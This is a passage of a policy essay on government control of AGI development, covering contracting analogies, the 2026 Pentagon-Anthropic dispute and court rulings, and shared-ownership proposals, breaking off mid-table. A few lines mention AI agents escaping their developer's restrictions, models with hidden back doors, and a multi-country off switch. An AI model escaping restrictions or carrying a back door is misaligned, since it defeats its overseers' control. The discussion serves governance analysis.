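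The prices NASA later paid for actual deliveries are better evidence. By mid-2017, according to Zapata, delivering a kilogram of cargo to the station had cost NASA about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, compared with $272,000 on the Space Shuttle. These figures include the cost of failed launches. Part of the Shuttle's higher cost was for carrying astronauts as well as cargo, but a saving of half to two-thirds is still large.

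### What the government supplied

NASA supplied nearly half of the money for developing the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo spacecraft. Through 2011, it paid SpaceX $396 million, while the company invested $454 million. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk put the company's total spending at $800 million, which included launch sites, a factory and several flights. The $300 million for Falcon 9 was therefore only part of what SpaceX needed to become a launch company.

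SpaceX also used earlier public research. It developed Dragon's heat shield from a material invented at a NASA laboratory, and its main engine used a type of fuel injector that had flown on the Apollo lunar lander.

NASA then guaranteed a market by ordering cargo flights from SpaceX and Orbital in December 2008, before Falcon 9 or either company's cargo spacecraft had flown. "We really need these guys to deliver," a NASA official said, according to Space.com's *NASA Taps SpaceX, Orbital Sciences to Haul Cargo to Space Station*. The first round of contracts eventually covered 31 missions worth $5.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* (2018). Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told Hackler and Wright that the company would probably be "limping instead of running" without NASA.

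Public support did not guarantee success. In the 1990s NASA let companies develop their own concepts for a reusable spaceplane, the X-33, but the program ended in 2001 without a flight. SpaceX is good evidence that a company can do a well-defined public job cheaply when the government pays for results and still has competent engineers to judge the work.

### The race to sequence the genome

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. At least 20 institutions in several countries took part. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, said they would do it in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Many observers thought Celera had prompted the change.

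Celera and the public Human Genome Project both published incomplete drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and declared the work complete in April 2003. The public project cost about $2.7 billion in total, far more than Celera spent, but the two costs are not comparable because the public project paid for years of mapping and method development. Celera started later, with better machines, and could combine the public data with its own.

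The groups had opposite rules on access. Public laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours, for anyone to use. Celera let academics use its data for noncommercial research but prohibited them from redistributing it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license. Companies paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes within about two years.

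### How Celera's control affected later research

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. She compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced that year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per gene in the other group. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

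The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes might have attracted less research under any rules. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001, which narrowed the gap in papers but did not close it.

She also followed the same genes over time. When the public project sequenced a Celera gene, which ended Celera's control of it, research on that gene increased. She estimated the increase at about 0.11 papers per gene each year, which is large compared with the average of 0.24.

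Her last test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict its release year. Scientists knew less about the links between genes and traits or diseases for the 2003 group, and this gap remained in most later years. The results were consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

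Companies could in theory have avoided this loss by buying licenses. But a company negotiating with Celera had to reveal its idea, and Celera might develop the same product. Academics could use the data for free, yet one scientist was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

Williams did not find that Celera was bad for genetics overall. If its entry made the whole genome available sooner, the benefit might have outweighed the harm from its restrictions. Some researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, so total research may have fallen by less than 20% to 30%.

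Patents on genes do not seem to have had the same effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared later work on genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. They found that patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented. After allowing for this, patents had on average no important effect on later research or commercial investment. This may be because patent applicants have to publish their inventions, whereas Celera restricted access to its data.

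Access to the genome data seems to have mattered more than whether a project was public or private. The government funded the open project, and a company, Celera, ran the restrictive one. A classified AGI laboratory would be government-run but more restrictive than Celera, which at least let anyone look at its data. The leading AI companies already keep their training methods secret, but they give the public access to finished models, which lets outside researchers study them. Moving the work to the state would end that access.

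### When private owners cut too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a private owner will save money in harmful ways, which the rocket and genome cases do not explain. In the model, a government that wants a service, such as a prison, can either employ a manager or pay a private owner who also manages it. No contract can cover every situation, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

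The manager can work on reducing costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. Let *e* be the effort spent on reducing costs and *i* the effort spent on improvements. The savings are *c(e)*, the damage to quality is *b(e)*, and the value of the improvements, after paying for them, is *β(i)*. In the best outcome for society, the manager continues each kind of work until one more dollar of effort brings exactly one more dollar of net benefit:

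*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*

A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep the savings, so the owner keeps cutting until *c′(e) = 1* and ignores the damage. The owner can profit from an improvement only by persuading the government to pay more. In the model, they split the gain equally, so the owner stops investing in improvements at *½β′(i) = 1*. The owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves too little.

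A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the two take the damage into account when they bargain. But the manager receives only *λ/2* of the net gain, where *λ* is the share of an idea's value that the government could not obtain without that manager. *λ* ranges from 0 for a manager who is easy to replace to 1 for one who is irreplaceable. Public managers therefore put too little work into both kinds of change. State ownership is better when cost cutting does serious damage that a contract can't prevent, and either improvements matter little or public employees have strong incentives to make them.

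Hart and colleagues give the example of a private detention center in New Jersey. The contract described what kinds of guards the company should hire, but the company met the terms with people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The company had also broken its contract by failing to train them properly, and the government had done little about it. The case shows how a contractor can save money on something that is hard to specify, though one facility proves little about private prisons in general.

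### A numerical example

Suppose the manager of an AI laboratory can spend $10 million of effort on finding a way to shorten safety tests. The shorter tests would save $40 million but add $32 million of expected harm to outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model. The contract requires only "adequate" testing, so they would not breach it. The manager could also spend $10 million of effort on a safety improvement worth $24 million to society.

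A private owner shortens the tests because doing so gains the owner $30 million after subtracting the cost of effort. Society loses $2 million, since the $40 million saving is less than the $42 million of harm and effort. The owner also makes the improvement, which earns the owner $12 million for $10 million of effort and gives society a net gain of $14 million. Together, the two changes leave society $12 million better off.

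A public manager with *λ* = 0.5 neither shortens the tests nor makes the improvement. Shortening the tests has a net value of $8 million before effort, but the manager would get only $2 million of that, and the improvement would pay the manager only $6 million. Society gains nothing, so private ownership is better here despite the harm. If the public manager were irreplaceable (*λ* = 1), the improvement would pay $12 million and the manager would make it. Society would then gain $14 million, $2 million more than under private ownership.

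The ranking changes much more if shorter tests cause $60 million of harm. Hart and colleagues leave out cases in which the harm exceeds the savings, but the same arithmetic applies. The private owner still shortens the tests, and society ends up $16 million worse off even with the safety improvement. A public manager's choices do not change, because the government would reject the shorter tests.

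That refusal depends on officials caring about the outsiders. If they were racing a foreign rival and counted only a quarter of the $60 million, shortening the tests would look worth $25 million to them before effort. An irreplaceable manager would get half of that, enough to cover the $10 million of effort. The state laboratory would then shorten its tests, and society would lose the same $16 million as under private ownership.

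Competition among companies would not solve this problem. In the model, competition helps when customers can judge quality and refuse to pay for a worse product. Here customers get the same product sooner, perhaps at a lower price, and the harm falls on other people.

Thierer would prefer general regulation, such as liability, to state ownership. If a private owner had to pay the full $32 million of harm, shortening the tests would lose money, and the owner would make only the safety improvement. Society would gain $14 million, as it would with the irreplaceable public manager, but without nationalization. Liability works only for harms a company can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

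### What carries over to AGI

Fixed-price contracts work best when both sides can measure success. NASA could weigh the cargo that arrived at the space station. A government could similarly pay AI companies by milestone for data centers, chips or a program that predicts protein structures. It could not easily set a milestone for a model that will never deceive its operators, because researchers have no reliable test for that. The government would also need more people who could judge the work.

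The cost comparison also applies only partly, because a state laboratory would buy its chips from the same suppliers as the companies. Staff made up about 30% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, so doubling staff costs alone would raise the total by about 30%. A laboratory run half as efficiently would see at least that increase, since poorly chosen experiments could also waste computing power.

Genome sequencing had a defined endpoint, so scientists could divide the DNA among laboratories and check how much remained. Nobody has a comparable plan for AGI, which makes Thierer's point about independent experiments stronger for AI than for sequencing.

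AGI resembles both weapons procurement and armed forces, on which Hart and colleagues reach different conclusions. They favor private weapons makers because innovation matters greatly and a government can specify how a weapon should perform. They think nuclear weapons and armies should stay public because a private owner could use them to extort the government. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a contractor to break the contract, which could be too late. On this reasoning, companies could make the components of an AGI project while the state controlled the finished system. However, the danger of AI-assisted coups weakens this case for public control.

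The largest difference is in what counts as a good result. Someone waiting for a new cancer drug would see fewer experiments and slower approvals as a serious drawback of state control, while someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would see slower progress as the purpose of a ban. Both could accept all of Thierer's predictions about innovation and still disagree about what to do.

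Supporters of a ban would also find the slowdown in these cases too small. If a state monopoly reduced the speed of AI research by 25%, a system that companies would have built in three years would take four. The delay might be even shorter if the government could commandeer the country's chips.

Most supporters of a ban still want faster progress on methods of controlling AI, but a secret state laboratory might slow that progress too. Governments could limit the slowdown by letting outside researchers study existing models and by requiring publicly funded teams to publish safety results quickly, as the Human Genome Project did with its sequences.

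## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and control without ownership

A government can control part of an AI company's work without banning the work or buying the company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models. When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from government business and from every company that works for the military. Two federal courts have reached different results, partly because they applied different laws.

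### The contract terms

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

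Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and to hack into enemy computers, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic set these limits by contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

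In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

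Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, believed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

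### The ultimatum and the ban

On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, in a social media post, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

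Hegseth's order, taken literally, could have ended Anthropic's work on frontier AI. The largest cloud companies that rent hardware to Anthropic also work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost that hardware without having broken any law. But the formal notice Anthropic received on March 4 covered only purchases for national security systems.

The government's behavior was inconsistent. On the same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

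### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, uses the terms "any person" and "manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the use of Section 4713.

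In March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on August 27 she ruled against the government. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given the company no hearing beforehand and exceeded its authority under section 3252. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

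In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation and called the questions under section 4713 "novel and difficult". It upheld the designation by two votes to one in its final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a company can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

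Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

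Both courts can be right about the statutes, since section 4713 is broader than section 3252, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But they disagree about motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements provoked the punishment, while Katsas concluded that its refusal of a contract term did. The ultimatum supports Katsas, because Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic signed. Lin's view is supported by the attacks on the company's "arrogance" and ideology in the February 27 posts, and by the ban on unrelated business with military contractors, which does nothing to make the Pentagon's software more reliable.

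Two days before Anthropic received the formal notice, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called Hegseth's announcement "political theater" in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*. They were right about the sweeping ban but too confident about the government's other options.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Going into December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems. Huamani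 reports that it could also bar contractors from using Claude on defense work (*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling had removed the ban on using Claude at other agencies and in contractors' unrelated business.

### Contract conditions and exclusion

A contract condition binds only a company that signs. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, spread over two years, was worth at most $25 million a quarter, a tiny fraction of the company's later revenue. A customer that small has little bargaining power, which may be one reason Hegseth turned to threats. The government could achieve much more through a contract with a willing company. It could pay the developer's staff to build AGI for the state, as it pays contractors to run its weapons laboratories, and could bar the staff from doing similar work for anyone else.

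Excluding a company from procurement takes away its government sales. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. The penalty is severe, but it doesn't prohibit research. The hypothetical company from earlier sections could lose every federal contract and still carry out its training run if its cloud supplier kept serving it. Exclusion also can't make anyone build for the state, and it drives the company's engineers away from government work.

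### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. A company that receives a priority order under the Act must accept it and fill it before all others. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. President Joe Biden used the Act more mildly in 2023, to require developers of powerful AI models to report their safety tests.

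Hegseth's threat raised a question the courts have not settled, whether a priority order can change a company's terms of sale as well as which deliveries it makes first. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that the company had negotiated special terms for the military from the start.

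The Pentagon might have gained little by winning that argument. It already had Claude, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so the order would mainly have removed the risk of breaching the contract. If the Pentagon wanted a version better at choosing targets, Anthropic's engineers would have had to train one. The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits forced labor, so the engineers could have resigned. Congress could in principle draft researchers into the armed forces, but that would require a new law, and reluctant conscripts are unlikely to do good research.

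Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, since a general can distrust a supplier because he depends on it. But that distrust explains looking for a second supplier much better than it explains banning the company's business with everyone else.

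The Act gives the president no power to outlaw AGI research. The president could use it to stop private training runs only by claiming the chips they need, and the Act may not allow that.

### Compulsory purchase and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at market value. The president also needs authority from Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

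A government would need a great deal of money to buy out a frontier developer. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, about one and a half times a year of Apollo-scale spending today, and its revenue has grown considerably since. Taking only the model weights might not save much. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and the weights and training methods would probably qualify. The government might also have to pay for lost customers. When the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Court ruled that compensation had to reflect the business the owners lost while they could not serve their customers.

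Prohibiting an activity usually costs the government less than taking it over. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose business the state had ended by banning alcohol. Modern courts also consider how much value the owner loses, so an AI company could still sue. But a government that prohibits a dangerous activity for everyone has a good defense.

A private-only ban would be harder to defend than a universal ban. If the government forbade the hypothetical company's training run and then carried it out with the company's code, the company could say that the government had taken its property for its own use. The government could hardly reply that it was only preventing harm. A universal ban could therefore cost taxpayers much less than one that moves the same work to a state laboratory.

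Of the four powers, only compulsory purchase could directly transfer a company's AGI work to the state. It would give the state the company's chips, buildings, model weights and notes. But researchers could still leave, because none of the four powers could make staff continue the work.

### Gradual control and the events of 2026

Corin Katzke, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, and Deric Cheng argued in 2024 that the US government would gain control of AI developers gradually. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single national project. They thought the government could get what it wanted without a full takeover, which would weaken the competition behind America's lead and require absorbing companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which would be very hard.

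Cheng and Katzke described a range of measures that could each become stricter. Oversight might begin with reports on new models and end with officials stationed inside the laboratories. Government contracts might grow into joint projects, and voluntary tests into licensing requirements. They expected officials to combine these measures as AI became more important to national security, and to nationalize companies only as a last resort. They called this process soft nationalization and stressed that they were predicting it, not recommending it.

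Much of what happened in 2026 fits the pattern of control without ownership, since all the leading developers stayed in private hands. In June Trump signed an order that invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. That month officials also had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because they believed users could get around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. The Cairo Review notes that nobody had settled who had the authority to make such a decision, so cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised.

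The Pentagon dispute fits Cheng and Katzke's account less well. They expected pressure to bring the companies closer to the state, but Hegseth's pressure pushed one of the best developers out of the Pentagon. Within a few days, he went from negotiating over a contract to threatening compulsion and then to a ban. One part of the government was excluding Anthropic while others sought its newest model. Their account is more useful for understanding which tools officials have than for predicting how coherently they will use them.

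The argument is also hard to disprove, because almost any measure short of a takeover counts as a gradual step. A stricter test would be whether each step lasted and left the government with more control. By that test, the 2026 record is mixed. The designation under the 2018 law has lasted so far, but Lin struck down the wider ban, the Fable 5 restriction was temporary, and the 30-day access remains voluntary.

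Gradual control would not ban private AGI work. Companies would still train the models and compete with one another, but the government would gain more influence over their security, customers and product releases. Cheng and Katzke also expected the US government to avoid slowing American developers unless China agreed to similar limits. Gradual control would therefore do very little for someone who wants a ban because they think private AGI is too dangerous to build.

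### What Altman and Karp said

The dispute made nationalization a common topic among AI executives. In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, Sam Altman said in response to questions on X that it had long seemed to him that building AGI might be better as a government project. He added that this did not look very likely on the current course, and that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important.

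Altman's remark is notable because he would lose the most valuable part of his company. But it is weak evidence of what he would accept in practice, since he did not propose that OpenAI stop, and the partnership he described would leave it in business with the government as a customer.

The same month, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned more bluntly at a technology conference that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away people's white-collar jobs and also refused to support the military. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon and gains when other companies cooperate with the military, so Karp was not a neutral observer. His political reasoning is still plausible, because a company that voters blame for unemployment will have few defenders when a president calls it unpatriotic. But the public might then want taxes, regulation or a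 ban, none of which would give the military better AI.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what he may lawfully do, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could add its own conditions, military policy would depend partly on which company had written the software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds that the military can't be certain of a critical system if the supplier reserves control over some of its lawful uses. This concern is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because a change in training can alter which tasks the next version will carry out.

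The argument is weaker where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. An agency can lawfully buy a great deal of commercial data about Americans, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed account of someone's life. If Congress has never considered that use, voters have not approved it in any meaningful sense. The government's own lawyers then decide, often in secret, what "all lawful uses" covers.

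Anthropic's case begins with a seller's ordinary freedom to decide what to sell. The company publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but it declined to supply Claude for two purposes, explained why, and offered to help with a replacement. It also knew much about how its model fails. A mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill people before any court or legislator learns of it.

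This case has gaps too. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so a frank warning about reliability might have worked as well as a contractual limit. Amodei's objection to surveillance was as much political as technical, since he thought existing law was inadequate. Many voters may agree with him, but he would have had the same power over the contract if they did not. Another company could use similar terms to block a military operation that most of the public supported.

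Both arguments allow the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but it is a much weaker justification for punishing Anthropic in its dealings with other customers. Such punishment would discourage future suppliers from raising concerns.

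The government needs strong powers over suppliers. A developer might hide a back door in its model, or fail to notice that its agents had escaped, as OpenAI did in July. The Pentagon should be able to remove such a product quickly. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law would protect a company that openly refuses a use, but it might also protect a careless one, because OpenAI had not meant its agents to escape. The majority's reading would apply to both kinds of company.

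Congress could instead write a law that tests whether a product behaves as its maker has said it will. A product with a hidden back door would fail, as would agents that break out of the company's own restrictions. A product with published limits on use would pass, though the Pentagon could still decline to buy it. Congress could also require a hearing before any exclusion lasts more than a few weeks, and limit the penalty to the systems at risk.

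A private-only ban would end this conflict by eliminating the private supplier. A state laboratory would have no terms of service, and the president would not have to negotiate with it. Its engineers could object or resign, but no company could refuse on their behalf, and no other employer in the country could lawfully hire them for the same work.

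## Proposals that keep private developers under shared ownership

A government could leave AGI development with companies but change who owns them. Some proposals would sell shares to investors around the world, while others would bring allied governments into a partnership or give the public a stake in every large AI company. Some of these proposals could also end independent AGI work by giving one company or partnership a monopoly.

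### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people and governments almost everywhere be free to buy their shares. He thinks the industry is already fairly close to this, since anyone with savings can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. He offers the model partly as a reason to resist nationalization.

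Bostrom's most detailed version has one American company, AGI Corp. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government could require a license for AGI work and grant one only to AGI Corp. That would be a private-only ban with an unusual exception, because the only lawful builder would be a private company. Bostrom doesn't choose between this version and one with several competing companies.

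A company can divide votes differently from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares. The other classes could be limited to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If 90% of the shares are class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, every 100 shares carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and the class C holders have about 85% of the votes but only 1% of the profits. Bostrom also wants votes spread widely, but this structure would let a company sell shares to the whole world while its founders kept control.

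The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also place data centers in several countries so that no government could seize them all. Bostrom also suggests a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centers, which would run only while messages from at least four countries kept arriving. At least six countries would then have to withhold their messages to stop the data centers.

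The government would keep its ordinary power to regulate. It could block unsafe products, vet staff and halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

Bostrom thinks this is safer than nationalization mainly because the company and the government could each restrain the other. Property law is also old and well tested, whereas a new AGI agency would have to improvise. Investors would supply the money. Foreign governments that owned shares would lose less if an American company succeeded, so they might race less hard. He concedes that China would probably continue its own projects.

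Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer to the rest of the world. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stocks, which is slightly more equal. But shares in one AI company could be much more concentrated than stocks overall, and his estimate measures wealth without accounting for unequal votes. An American with no savings would do better under equal national ownership. A poor farmer in Malawi would get almost nothing directly from either model, unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

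The model depends heavily on the host government's promises, which a later Congress could repeal. Bostrom accepts that AGI companies might be more tempting to seize than weapons makers, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people. He also expects regulators to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. The government might then need officials inside the company or a formal partnership with it. Bostrom acknowledges that this could amount to soft nationalization, which involves much of what he wants to avoid.

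### An allied partnership for the largest training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of AI companies, the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Companies would then stop training frontier models separately but could still profit from the joint ones. The partnership would be led by the United States, unlike the international laboratory in the MAGIC proposal.

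Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought governments would be reluctant to borrow that much, while investors already wanted to pay. This argument for sharing costs is weaker than it was in 2024, because the largest technology companies now invest on that scale themselves.

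Belfield's argument about resources has held up better. The United States depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chip-making machines, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap energy. If the United States excluded its allies, they could withhold these resources and start their own project, though Belfield doubts that Asian allies would risk losing American military protection.

Belfield argues that pooling the runs would make them safer, partly because the partnership's lead would leave time for testing. Members would also want to know when a run would start, how much computing it would use and what the risk assessments had found. This would make it harder for a president to order a reckless run in secret or plan a surprise attack with the resulting system. The partnership could also show China an edited version of this information as evidence of peaceful intent.

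Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, because voting by member states could leave it outvoted or deadlocked. Allies and companies could object or leave, but their threat to leave would be strongest at the start, when the project still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. Once a model existed, its weights would be in an American data center under American guard, and a departing ally might get nothing. After the Manhattan Project, the United States similarly denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb they had helped develop.

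Under strict security, researchers might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and accept intrusive vetting and limits on travel. Belfield thinks this would severely affect recruitment and slow the research.

### The shareholding plans of 2026

Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4825, on June 18, 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. It would give the public a 50% stake in every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would cover chip makers as well as developers.

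The companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the government. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The public would get half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, which is very little time to break up a company like Alphabet.

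A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the same protection that members of the Atomic Energy Commission had. The board representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

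The bill has been in committee since it was introduced and, like the superintelligence ban, will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. The government doesn't owe compensation for an ordinary tax, but challengers could argue that demanding half of a company is a taking of property, which does require compensation.

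The Trump administration has discussed a voluntary version of shared ownership, in which companies would give the government shares and the government would use the returns for public purposes, such as payments to households (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sam Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, and Trump endorsed it in June 2026. By then his administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

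OpenAI made a more specific offer, proposing to give the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks in July, as political pressure on the company was rising. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) described the offer as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company.

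### Income and control

Suppose investors value the hypothetical company from earlier sections at $1 trillion, and it pays $20 billion a year in dividends. Its board has ten directors, and the planned training run requires approval from a majority of them. Voting shareholders choose directors in proportion to their holdings. The United States has about 340 million people.

| Public holding | Dividends a year | Per person | Power over the training run |
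|---|---|---|---|
| 5% without votes | $1 billion | About $3 | None |
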